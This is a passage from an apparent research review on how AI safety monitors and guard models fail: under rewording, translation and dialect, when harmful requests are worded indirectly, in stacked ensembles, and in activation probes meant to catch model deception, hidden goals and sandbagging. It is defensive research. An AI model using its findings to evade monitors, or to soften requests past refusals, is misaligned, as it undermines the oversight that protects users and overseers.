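| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 27.3 → 16.7 | 88.1 → 78.4 | 49.4 → 30.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.3 → 18.2 | 84.4 → 56.0 | 9.7 → 4.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.6 → 25.0 | 90.7 → 56.3 | 11.5 → 10.2 |

Fourteen of the 18 rates fell. Of the four that rose, three were in the confidently safe band. Even before training, the flip rate in that band was as high as 49% for unusual styles, compared with less than 1% for ordinary paraphrases. A guard that passes a test with ordinary paraphrases may therefore still raise many false alarms when someone writes in an unusual style.

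### Rewording only the user's request

In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's study, each guard reads the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and its proposed next action, then allows or blocks that action. The test set has 1,220 steps from simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, of which 352 are unsafe. Demirkiran and Ernstberger changed only the wording of the 58 user requests and kept everything else byte-for-byte identical.

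Each request had six new English versions: one with typos, one with different vocabulary, one terse, one polite and wordy, one casual, and one paraphrased by a person. It was also translated into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. A new version counted as equivalent only if a competent assistant would respond to it with the same actions, in the same order and with the same conditions and permissions.

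This check was stricter than Pinneri and Louizos's. Two models from different companies each accepted at least 516 of the 522 English, German, French and Turkish versions, and a person read them all. None of the researchers reads Swahili or Amharic, so for those languages they relied on the two models and on translations back into English. They corrected four Amharic requests, including one in which "highest-rated" had become "highly rated".

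The table shows results for nine of the 19 guards. The last two columns are adjusted flip rates in percentage points.

| Guard | Type | Placebo flip rate (%) | English rewording | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Frontier | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Frontier | 1.7 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | Open, mid-sized | 4.2 | +0.5 | +2.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Open, small | 1.6 | +1.3 | +2.0 |
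| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | Open, small | 3.8 | +1.4 | +3.9 |
| Safiron 8B | Purpose-built | 0.4 | +1.3 | +2.9 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | Purpose-built | 4.5 | +1.4 | +3.4 |
| AgentDoG 4B | Purpose-built | 2.4 | +1.8 | +4.3 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | Purpose-built | 1.6 | +3.5 | +7.7 |

English rewording raised no general-purpose guard's flip rate more than 1.4 points above its placebo rate. Translation had a larger effect, especially on small guards and on the four built specifically to judge agents. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average adjusted flip rate rose from 1.5 points for French to 4.4 for Amharic.

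The errors also differed by guard size. Guards with at least 12 billion parameters never missed significantly more attacks after translation, but several blocked more harmless steps. Recall fell significantly only in guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The worst drop was in Nemotron Nano 9B, from 54% in English to about 47% in Amharic.

English rewording hardly affected recall, but a change of tone sometimes affected false positives. Polite, wordy requests lowered Nemotron 3 Nano 4B's false positive rate by 4.8 points and raised Qwen 3.5 9B's by 3.0, so an operator could not correct for politeness with a single rule for all guards.

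A small average change can also hide large changes on individual requests. TS-Guard changed 9.3% of its verdicts in Turkish overall, but on one request for a hotel recommendation in Paris, the share of the agent's steps it blocked rose from 12% to 92% in Turkish, which would have made the agent almost unusable for that request.

Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts when the user's request was reworded because its verdicts did not depend on the request. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request entirely, all 3,660 verdicts stayed the same, since the agent's history contained enough information to judge the steps. A monitor can do without the request only when the request adds nothing to that history. When Anthropic's monitor for coding agents could not see users' messages, it blocked things they had asked for.

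### Why the two studies differ

Pinneri and Louizos found that guards reversed about half of their confident "unsafe" verdicts, while Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that English rewording barely mattered. Part of the difference comes from how they counted flips. Pinneri and Louizos did not subtract a placebo, and they counted an answer as flipped if any one of its several paraphrases changed the verdict. They also reported flip rates by band. If 22 of the 1,500 answers were on the unsafe side, which would fit the published percentages, Llama Guard 3 8B flipped on only about 1.4% of all answers.

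Differences in counting do not fully explain why the two studies' results differ. All six of Pinneri and Louizos's guards changed their verdicts on more than half of the unsafe answers when the wording changed. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's study, the only significant loss of recall after English rewording was 1.3 points, for one guard and one style.

A more important difference is which text changed. Pinneri and Louizos reworded the answer that the guard was judging. Demirkiran and Ernstberger kept the judged action the same and reworded a request that helps to explain it. In about 60% of their steps, the agent's history restated most of the original request, so the guard could still read the old wording. Their results show that a guard can tolerate reworded context, but they don't show whether it would tolerate rewording of the text it judges.

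The guards also differ in generation. The six that Pinneri and Louizos tested are older and have at most 9 billion parameters, whereas Demirkiran and Ernstberger included some of the strongest models of 2026. Other studies suggest that both differences matter. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that retelling answers as stories raised the share of harmful answers missed by 12 to 24 percentage points for three older safety judges, including ShieldGemma. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) kept the answers unchanged and added remarks that affected only their tone. The remarks flipped at most about 2% of correct verdicts for any of eight judges, and for one current guard the effect was within its own noise. But adding a remark is a milder change than rewording the whole answer. A direct test would give 2026 guards fully reworded answers and subtract the effect of a placebo.

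None of these rewordings deliberately varied explicitness, a special kind of rewording that Karne found can change a guard's verdict.

### Dialect and false flags

Long before guard models, the verdicts of offensive-language classifiers varied with dialect, which most writers do not choose as a disguise. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two collections of tweets labelled by paid workers. One classifier wrongly flagged as offensive 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. The other wrongly flagged 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive.

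Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem. The first classifier correctly classified 94.3% of the tweets in African American English and 87.5% of the others, probably because the workers had labelled most tweets in that dialect as offensive. A classifier could then score well by treating the dialect itself as a sign of offence.

The labels were part of the cause. Sap and colleagues asked new workers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. Without further information, the workers answered yes 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when they were told the dialect and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. Classifiers trained on the original labels therefore learned some of the labelers' misreadings.

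Sap and colleagues compared different tweets in each dialect, so differences in content could explain part of the gap. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used matched pairs instead. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 4,616 image-generation prompts in five dialects of English, then ran the prompts through several safety filters. The table shows results for OpenAI's moderation service and NSFW-T, a small open classifier.

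| Dialect | Harmless prompts flagged by NSFW-T (%) | Harmful prompts flagged by OpenAI's service (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6 | 30.0 |
| African American | 32.4 | 26.9 |
| Chicano | 43.8 | 28.2 |
| Singaporean | 21.3 | 28.5 |
| Indian | 15.7 | 29.8 |
| Jamaican | 8.0 | 25.4 |

NSFW-T raised many more false alarms for some dialects. OpenAI's service raised almost none for any dialect, but it missed more harmful prompts in most of them. An audit that counted only false alarms would have found nothing wrong with it. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that both errors come from judging a message by its surface form. They warn that making a filter less sensitive to a dialect to reduce false alarms also gives its speakers less protection.

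To check whether the filters were reacting to dialect or to any unfamiliar text, Kim and colleagues added typos to the standard prompts, adjusting the number until each prompt's numerical representation had shifted as much as it did in the dialect version. Typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by at most 0.4 points, so unfamiliar spelling does not explain its false positives. For OpenAI's service, typos accounted for 2.8 of the 4.6 points of recall lost on Jamaican English, so much of that loss may reflect unfamiliar text in general.

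Training on more varied text largely removed the gap. When Kim and colleagues retrained NSFW-T's underlying model on standard prompts alone, its false positive rates on dialects and standard English differed by an average of 11.5 points. The difference fell to 0.1 points when dialect prompts made up just 1% of the training data, and it disappeared with equal shares of all six varieties. This supports the idea, suggested by the experiment with Bible translations, that a monitor should be trained on harmful and harmless content in every style.

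However, the test was easy. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so the model could partly have learned to tell the collections apart, and its accuracy was close to 100%. GPT-5.4 also wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, and no native speakers checked them, so the retrained filter could do worse on prompts that speakers of these dialects write themselves.

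## How plainly an aim is stated, and why monitors mistake it for harm

Explicitness is how directly a request states its aim. Changing it affects what the request reveals about its purpose, while changing dialect or punctuation may not. Harmless requests vary in explicitness too. Someone who wants to avoid a dinner can ask "What might a person say if an evening out didn't suit them?", "How do I turn down a dinner invitation?" or "I can't stand these people. Tell me how to get out of their dinner."

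The same advice would satisfy all three versions, so by the test for politeness described earlier, they differ in style. But only the blunt version gives the writer's reason, and the indirect one never mentions that the writer has been invited anywhere. Claims and omissions count as content. Explicitness therefore falls between style and content, because it changes how much the text reveals about the reasons and circumstances behind a request without changing the request itself.

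Explicitness gives a monitor some real information, such as when a user says they want to hurt someone. But a monitor makes a mistake when it treats the absence of such a statement as a sign that the request is harmless.

### One request at three levels

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test collections and had a language model write the missing versions so that each request had an indirect, direct and blunt wording. Two models then scored how explicit each version was, from 1 to 10. They also judged whether a full answer to the new version would satisfy the original request, and vice versa. Karne kept a set of three only if the scores rose by at least two points from level to level and both judges agreed that the request had not changed. The average scores were 3.3, 6.2 and 9.1.

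Two people checked 100 of the sets. They judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of the sets, and they picked the version meant to be least explicit in 88% and 83%. But they often swapped the direct and blunt versions, and got the full order right in only 38% and 33% of the sets, compared with 17% by guessing. The contrast between indirect wording and the other two is therefore more reliable than the contrast between direct and blunt.

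Indirect versions differ from the others in more than explicitness. Only 14 of the 647 original requests were indirect, so a model wrote nearly all the indirect versions. They are also the longest, with a median of 46 tokens, compared with 20 for direct versions and 32 for blunt ones. Neither authorship nor length easily explains the results below. A model also wrote about half of the direct and blunt versions, and monitors flagged blunt versions more often than direct ones even though the blunt ones are longer. But an indirect version could use a hypothetical, a story or a pretext, and Karne did not test these framings separately from indirectness.

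### Counting only the requests a model would answer

Karne gave Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT every version eight times and counted a request as answered if at least one response gave the harmful help. The model answered 12 of the 647 requests in blunt wording, 71 in direct wording and 340 in indirect wording. It refused 344 requests in blunt wording but answered them in a softer version. Qwen3-32B answered 27, 114 and 482 requests in the same three wordings.

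These counts matter for judging a monitor. Flagging a request that the model would refuse anyway prevents little harm, though it may help an operator find an account that someone is misusing. Missing a request that the model answers lets the harm through. Ordinary recall mixes the two:

recall = a · (recall on answered requests) + (1 − a) · (recall on refused requests)

Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 77% of the 647 harmful requests that were worded directly. Gemma refused 576 of these without the guard and answered the other 71, or 11%. The guard flagged only 35% of the requests that Gemma answered.

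Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, put the argument in another form by treating the model's refusal as a detector in its own right. Suppose the model refuses a share π of the harmful requests. A monitor set to raise the same number of false alarms flags a share r of those refused requests and a share s of the answered ones. The monitor's advantage over the model's refusal is then:

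gain = (1 − π) · s − π · (1 − r)

The subtracted term is the share of all harmful requests that the model refused but the monitor missed. It can only lower the total, so a monitor can beat the model's own refusals only by catching harmful requests that the model answered.

These findings depend on correctly labelling which requests were answered. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this rule had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals that used phrases not on the list. Karne's labels are more reliable because a language model judged the full response. Two people labelled 300 of the responses and agreed with the model almost exactly on refusals. Most disagreements were over replies that the model labelled evasive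 and the people labelled answered, so Karne's counts of answered requests are probably too low.

### What the monitors missed

Four of Karne's monitors are guard models that read only the prompt: Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The other three use Gemma's activations. One is a probe that reads the last token of the request, and another is a probe that learns which tokens to weight. The third, Latent Guard, measures whether a prompt's activations are more similar to the average activations of 100 harmful prompts or of 100 harmless ones. Karne set each monitor's threshold for a 1% false positive rate on the WildChat prompts and kept it fixed across the three levels.

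The table gives percentages, except in the last column, which counts misses among the 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly and answered when they were worded more softly.

| Monitor | Flagged, blunt | Flagged, indirect | Indirect and refused: flagged | Indirect and answered: flagged | Missed of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94 | 15 | 26 | 4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99 | 40 | 55 | 26 | 245 |
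| WildGuard | 99 | 54 | 63 | 47 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76 | 59 | 63 | 55 | 153 |
| Last-token probe | 94 | 43 | 67 | 21 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 99 | 45 | 71 | 22 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 87 | 44 | 66 | 24 | 261 |

Every monitor flagged fewer requests in indirect wording than in blunt wording. At all three levels of directness, every monitor also flagged a smaller share of the requests that Gemma answered than of those it refused. On indirect requests, this gap was smallest for gpt-oss-safeguard, but on direct ones it flagged 78% of the refused requests and 39% of the answered ones. Its scores were so close to the maximum that 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed between runs on identical text, so Karne had to use the majority verdict from three runs.

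Looser thresholds reduce the misses but don't eliminate them. When Karne allowed a false positive rate of 10%, WildGuard missed only 39 of the 344 requests, but Llama Guard 3 still missed 272. The results also depend on which harmless prompts are used to set the thresholds. When Karne used a second collection of real conversations, again allowing a 1% false positive rate, all seven monitors missed more requests than before, and the best missed 258.

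Training on labelled examples can teach guards this habit. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) argues that training favours simple cues, such as sensitive keywords, and that a model comes to rely on them before it learns the more complicated signs of harmful intent. Blunt requests often contain such cues. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents another guard, likewise reports in its error analysis that the guard missed harm phrased indirectly, without explicit keywords.

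### Whether an indirect request is a milder one

One objection is that people who ask more gently are asking for less harmful things. If so, it was correct for Gemma to answer them and for the monitors not to flag their requests.

Karne tested this by grading Gemma's answers against the original request instead of the softened wording. Two automatic graders both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests, or 86%. Two people also read 200 of the answers next to the original requests, without being told that the model might have seen another wording, and judged whether each answer delivered what was requested in usable form. One said yes for all 198 answers they labelled, and the other said yes for 194 of 200.

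The softer wording therefore obtained the same harmful help in most cases, which answers the objection well if a monitor's job is to stop such help. Differences in severity between broad topics do not explain the gap in flagging rates between answered and refused requests either. Karne divided the indirect requests into eight categories of harm, and in every category the four guards together flagged refused requests 1.1 to 1.9 times as often as answered ones.

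But the grading applies to the answer, and a harmful answer does not prove that the person asking meant harm. A novelist and a thief could send the same indirect question and receive the same usable reply. In this experiment, "intent held fixed" means that judges considered all three versions to be the same request. How likely each wording is to come from someone who means harm depends on who uses the service.

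### Why a second monitor adds little

Operators often run several monitors so that one might catch what another misses. The simplest arrangement flags a request if any monitor does. When Karne left each monitor at its 1% threshold, the best pair, WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, cut the misses from 153 to 108. Part of that improvement came from a looser standard, because the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 when it was set to flag the same share of harmless prompts.

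Karne then tightened the thresholds until the two monitors in each pair together flagged at most 1% of harmless prompts. None of the 21 pairs beat the best single monitor. Combining all seven monitors was worse, with 184 misses. Averaging two monitors' rankings, instead of flagging a prompt when either one did, helped only one pair, again WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, which missed 133.

Karne attributes this to a shared blind spot, and 15 of the 21 pairs of monitors did miss the same requests more often than they would if they failed independently. The excess was small, though. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard both missed 203 of the 344 requests, compared with about 180 expected if their failures were independent. No other pair had a larger excess.

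The blind spot is easier to see in each monitor's own miss rate on these 344 requests. WildGuard missed about 1% of the full set in blunt wording but 51% of the 344 in the wordings that Gemma answered. Llama Guard 3 missed 6% and 93%, respectively. Soft wording raised both monitors' miss rates, and the calculation for independent monitors starts from those raised rates, so it already includes most of the weakness they share.

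*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found a similar pattern among defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. For pairs of defences that did not include a guard classifier, 71% of the tendency to fail together disappeared once the analysis controlled for how hard it was to obtain each harmful behaviour from the undefended model. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's measurements showing that when programmers write several versions of one program, the versions do not fail independently. Buying a guard from a second company does not protect an operator if both guards depend on blunt wording.

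### Pushing a guard's activations towards bluntness

Karne also looked for the effect of wording inside the models. Subtracting the average activations of harmless prompts from those of harmful ones gives a direction, and a prompt's position along it serves as a harm reading. In Gemma, readings for the 344 requests were 3.8 standard deviations lower in the wording Gemma answered than in the blunt wording. In Qwen3Guard, they were 2.1 standard deviations lower. But a direction built from blunt harmful examples may partly measure bluntness, so a lower reading does not prove that the model detects less harm.

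A steering test, in which researchers change a model's activations while it runs, offers more direct evidence. For half of the requests, Karne averaged the difference between Qwen3Guard's activations on the blunt version and on the indirect version, at eight of the guard's layers. Karne then took indirect requests from the other half that Gemma had answered, left their text unchanged, and added a multiple α of this average difference to the activations h of every token in the prompt:

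h′ = h + α · average(h_blunt − h_indirect)

Setting α = 1 moves the activations by the average distance they move when a request changes from indirect to blunt. Karne repeated the test with three other directions. One had its component along the harm direction removed, one came from harmless prompts rewritten at the same levels, and the third was random. The table gives the percentage of requests flagged.

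| Direction added | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitness | 26 | 57 | 91 | 100 |
| Explicitness without the harm component | 26 | 40 | 57 | 85 |
| Explicitness from harmless prompts | 26 | 47 | 70 | 96 |
| Random | 26 | 28 | 28 | 26 |

The direction from harmless prompts is the strongest evidence, because it still led the guard to flag almost everything even though it cannot contain any difference in how harmful two requests are.

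Even so, the test cannot show how Qwen3Guard normally reaches its verdicts. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove that infinitely many steering directions have nearly the same effect on a model's output. In one experiment, two sentiment directions pointed largely opposite ways but changed the output about equally. So flipping a verdict by steering does not show which feature the guard uses. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost always produces activations that no real prompt could produce, so steering results are weak evidence about what a user could achieve with words.

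Karne steered only one guard, Qwen3Guard, and treats the test as consistent with the other results, not as proof of them. Steering harmless requests would also help. If the same steering made Qwen3Guard flag those, bluntness alone would be enough for an "unsafe" verdict. The stronger and simpler evidence that wording matters is that the guards flagged fewer of the same 647 requests when the wording was softer.

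### Training on every level of explicitness

The experiment with Bible translations suggested that developers could remove a shortcut by presenting the same content in every style. Karne tried this with explicitness, varying how plainly each request stated its aim. Consistency training pushes a guard towards the verdict it already gives most wordings of a request. Karne used labels, so the guard could also learn from requests that it had misjudged in most wordings.

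Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and kept the other 197 for testing. After each round, Karne reset the threshold to give a 1% false positive rate. The main test measured recall on indirectly worded versions of 105 held-out requests, all of which Gemma had answered in that wording. Two more tests measured false alarms, one on harmless prompts in indirect wording and the other on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The last test measured average recall on 24 sets of harmful prompts from other benchmarks. All results are percentages.

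| Harmful training examples | Harmless training examples | Recall, answered indirect requests | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | XSTest prompts flagged | Recall, 24 other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | None | 24 | <1 | <1 | 44 |
| Original wording | Ordinary prompts | 42 | <1 | 14 | 46 |
| All three levels | Ordinary prompts | 98 | 16 | 11 | 64 |
| All three levels | All three levels | 89 | 1 | 9 | 55 |
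| All three levels | All three levels, plus hard negatives | 91 | 2 | 8 | 44 |
| All three levels | All three levels, with and without alarming words, plus a penalty | 88 | 1 | 5 | 52 |

Training the guard on the harmful requests as the benchmarks word them helped only modestly, because almost all of them are direct or blunt. Adding requests worded at the other levels of directness raised recall on the indirect requests to 98%. But indirect wording appeared only in the harmful training examples, so the guard began to flag 16% of harmless prompts that were worded indirectly.

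Karne then rewrote the harmless prompts at the same three levels. False alarms on indirect prompts fell to 1%, and recall fell only to 89%. The same process had produced the training and test requests, so a guard could have learned to recognise its phrasing instead of the harm. Recall stayed high even when harmless examples had that phrasing too, which addresses this concern.

The guard still flagged 9% of the XSTest prompts. A common remedy is to add hard negatives, which are harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. Karne used 1,350 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of safe requests that models tend to refuse. The XSTest figure barely changed, and recall on the other benchmarks fell back to its original 44%. The OR-Bench prompts are mostly indirect requests on sensitive subjects, and all are labeled "safe", so the guard learned to treat indirect phrasing as safe. When Karne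 added them to the training set without the three levels, recall on the answered indirect requests fell to 4%.

What did reduce the false alarms was a set of safe requests with alarming words, again at every level, together with a penalty for changing the guard's verdicts on harmless text. For each training example, Karne's loss was:

loss = −log p(correct verdict) + [1 if harmless, otherwise 0] · Σ p(v) · log [ p(v) / q(v) ]

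The sum is over the guard's possible verdicts v, where p(v) is the probability that the guard gives verdict v during training and q(v) is the probability that the original guard gave it. This cut false alarms on XSTest from 9% to 5%, but it also lowered recall on requests framed with persuasive arguments from 36% to 23%.

The same sequence worked on Llama Guard 3, with larger side effects. Harmful examples at every level raised its recall on the answered indirect requests from 5% to 99% but made it flag 38% of harmless indirect prompts. Adding harmless examples at every level cut that false positive rate to 1% and lowered recall to 90%.

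An operator could get some of this gain from a looser threshold, but how much depends on the test. The original Qwen3Guard caught only 68% of the answered indirect requests at a false positive rate of 10%, so a looser threshold could not replace the training there. On the 24 other benchmarks, the original caught 53% at a false positive rate of 2%, close to the 55% that the guard trained on both sets of levels caught at 1%. At the 2% setting, the original also flagged fewer XSTest prompts than the trained guard. Training helped much less on the unfamiliar benchmarks than on the indirect requests.

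### Every style under both labels

Each failure in this sequence has the same cause. A way of writing appeared under one label only, and the guard used it as a shortcut to that label. *Competency Problems* (2021) states the remedy as a general condition on training data for language tasks. No single feature should carry information about the label, which for two equally common labels means that for every style:

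Pr(harmful | style) = Pr(harmless | style) = ½

Feng, Zang and colleagues (*When Refusal Looks Safe*, 2026) audited a widely used training set for guard models and found that all 10,651 responses refusing a harmful prompt were labelled "unharmful", so the language of refusal appeared only under that label.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) provides independent support from a different kind of monitor, probes trained to detect instructions planted in the material an agent reads. The developers added harmless copies of this material, without the planted instructions, to the training data. Wrong flags on such copies fell from 59% to 17% in one test and from 39% to 6% in another. In the second test, however, detection of one type of attack also fell, from 89% to 58%.

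The condition is hard to meet for more than a few styles at once. Karne replaced the ordinary harmless prompts with prompts that all contained alarming words. The guard then gave near-maximum scores to 7% to 11% of ordinary prompts, because it had never seen plain text labelled "safe". To hold false positives at 1%, Karne had to raise the threshold so far that recall on the answered indirect requests fell to 40%.

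Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar found a similar shift in false alarms. They included many harmless but alarming-sounding requests in the training data, and their probes learned not to flag them. But with a threshold chosen on those requests, a typical probe flagged 59% of harmless prompts made to look like jailbreaks, while the models themselves refused 4%.

Balancing each style separately may not be enough either. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) points out that a model that can exploit single words can also exploit combinations of them. Suppose half of the indirect examples are harmful, and so are half of the examples with alarming words. If the data contain no harmless example that is both indirect and alarmingly worded, the guard could still learn that the combination always means harm. Karne's last training set avoids this gap by including safe requests with alarming words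 at all three levels, but the number of combinations grows quickly with every style a developer adds.

### When bluntness is evidence

Balanced training has a cost, because explicitness can be real evidence of harm. *Competency Problems* makes the same concession about film reviews, where the word "amazing" may legitimately go with praise. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds of harm, given blunt wording = odds of harm overall × Pr(blunt | harmful) / Pr(blunt | harmless)

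In an invented example, two services each receive 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. On the first, people with harmful aims usually state them, and few other users write bluntly about harm. On the second, people with harmful aims have learned that blunt requests get refused, and many of the other users are crime writers and security staff who describe harm plainly.

| | First service | Second service |
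|---|---|---|
| Blunt harmful requests | 60 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Blunt harmless requests | 99 of 9,900 | 990 of 9,900 |
| Chance that a blunt request is harmful | 38% | 0.5% |
| Chance that any other request is harmful | 0.4% | 1.1% |

Blunt wording multiplies the odds of harm by 60 on the first service, so a monitor that ignored it would lose useful evidence. On the second service, blunt wording halves the odds, and a monitor that treated it as a sign of harm there too would flag crime writers and miss most of the people it was meant to stop.

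Public benchmarks resemble the first service, as 633 of Karne's 647 requests were originally worded in a direct or blunt style. A guard can therefore score well on them by relying on a link between style and harm that fails once users change how they ask. Making every style equally common under both labels in the training data sets the multiplier to 1. This lowers accuracy somewhat on the first service but keeps style from misleading the guard on the second.

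All of these requests represent what users ask, and even there a monitor assesses only what the text expresses. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) states this limit for its own probes, which it tests on the expressed request and not on hidden intent or whether the user has permission. The multiplier could be different again for text that a model writes to pursue its own aim, and Karne's figures include no estimate of how plainly a model would state such an aim.

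## Reading intent from a model's internal activations

Karne's probes used a model's activations and still missed more than half of the indirect requests. In that case the intent was the user's, and the model could infer it only from the user's words. When a model writes the text itself, its activations might contain information that its words lack. For example, a monitor that reads only the model's sentence "I have no hidden goal" cannot tell whether the model is lying.

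Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested almost exactly this case. Both of the research models they used denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one of them had it. They removed the models' written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. Their probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995, flagging 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones. They had trained the probe on other material, so it could not have learned to recognise the two models.

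This is strong evidence that activations can contain information that the text does not. But the information here is about what a model believes rather than what it intends. Hollinsworth and colleagues use probes to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements that a model believes to be false. They deliberately do not try to detect deceptive intent or true statements that mislead. Other researchers have tried to detect intent.

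### Honest and dishonest instructions

The best-known attempt is the instruction-pair probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues presented in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to build one:

1. Take a short factual sentence, such as one that calls the blue whale the largest mammal.
2. Insert the sentence as the model's answer after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world." Then do the same with "deceptive" in place of "honest".
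3. Record the activations at one layer for each token of the sentence, except the last five.
4. Repeat this for a few hundred facts, and fit a logistic regression that predicts from a token's activations which instruction came before it.

For a token with activations h, learned weights w and a constant b, the regression estimates:

Pr(dishonest instruction) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

To score a new answer, the developers average over its tokens.

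The developers drop the last five tokens of each sentence because those usually determine whether it is true. For example, a sentence that begins "The blue whale is the" can still end in "largest" or "smallest". If the endings were included, the probe could learn to detect whether the statement is true, but the developers want it to detect the state the instruction has put the model in.

The design also controls for the content and style of the answer. Each sentence appears word for word under both labels, so it cannot predict the label. The design does not control for the wording of the instruction, because the word "deceptive" appears under only one label.

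Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe detected deception that looked quite different from its training data, with AUROCs above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. But when they built the same kind of probe for Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from Google, it scored only 0.518 on deliberate underperformance.

### What made some probes better than others

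Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 of these probes, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens. They estimated how much of the variation in the probes' performance each factor accounted for. The table gives the percentages for Gemma and a larger model from Meta.

| Factor | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| Layer | 2.7 | 5.8 |
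| Set of facts | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6 | 0.3 |

They conclude that the probes detect intent rather than content, reasoning that a change of facts should have affected a probe more if it had learned something about whales or history.

The experiment supports the part about content, at least for simple facts, but it does not establish that what remains is intent. The percentages depend on how much each factor varied, and the instructions could range from white lies to forgery, while the facts were all short statements about the world. Slight rewordings of a single instruction, combined with facts from very different kinds of text, might have reversed the result. The analysis also explains why some probes work better than others, not what a good probe responds to.

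Natarajan and colleagues then compared probes on ten collections of honest and deceptive answers. With the standard instruction pair, the probes' average AUROC was 0.689. With the best single alternative, which they chose using separate examples, it was 0.721. They also wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment. Using the best of these for each collection gave an average of 0.797.

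They chose those last probes after running every probe on each collection, and reported only the best scorer. The highest of 16 scores will usually beat the average even if the probes differ only by luck. Two checks suggest luck is not the whole explanation. When they chose the highest-scoring probe on half of a collection, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. And on artificial examples of a known type, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types. But it ranked among the top three probes for only eight types, so an operator who knows which type of deception to expect cannot be sure the matching probe is the right choice.

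On one collection, in which models knew a fact but were under pressure to lie about it, the standard probe's AUROC was 0.374. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and has to say whether the company knew of software problems before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

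### Honest answers that look deceptive

Gupta and colleagues warn that activations are only proxies for intention. They tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes, the instruction-pair probe and one built from role-playing scenarios in which a character had a reason to lie. All the test answers resembled deception but were honest in context, so every flag was a false positive.

In some tests, the model openly said something false, through sarcasm or in a game of "wrong answers only". In others, it spoke as a medieval peasant or a visiting alien, whose mistakes come from ignorance. The remaining tests reused lies from the role-playing scenarios. For instance, the model played an actor rehearsing a student's excuse, "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week", or translated or paraphrased someone else's lie.

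| Honest task | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, wrong answers only, counterfactuals, recital | 87–100% for both probes |
| Medieval peasant | 4% for the instruction-pair probe, 96% for the role-playing probe |
| Alien, paraphrase, translation | Below 36% for both probes |

The sarcasm and the games show that the probes can respond even when the model isn't trying to mislead anyone. These tests can't show what the probes are responding to, because the answers were both false and playful. The instruction-pair probe flagged only 4% of the peasant's answers, although many were presumably false, so falsehood alone probably doesn't trigger it. The alien's answers are less informative, because in the published example the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country.

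The probes flagged at least 87% of the recitals of lies but less than 36% of the translations of lies. The deceptive content was similar, so the probes may be reacting to whether the model speaks as the liar or passes on someone else's words. The published translation and paraphrase also include honest remarks about the task, such as a note that the meaning is unchanged. Averaging over those tokens would lower the score, which could also explain the difference.

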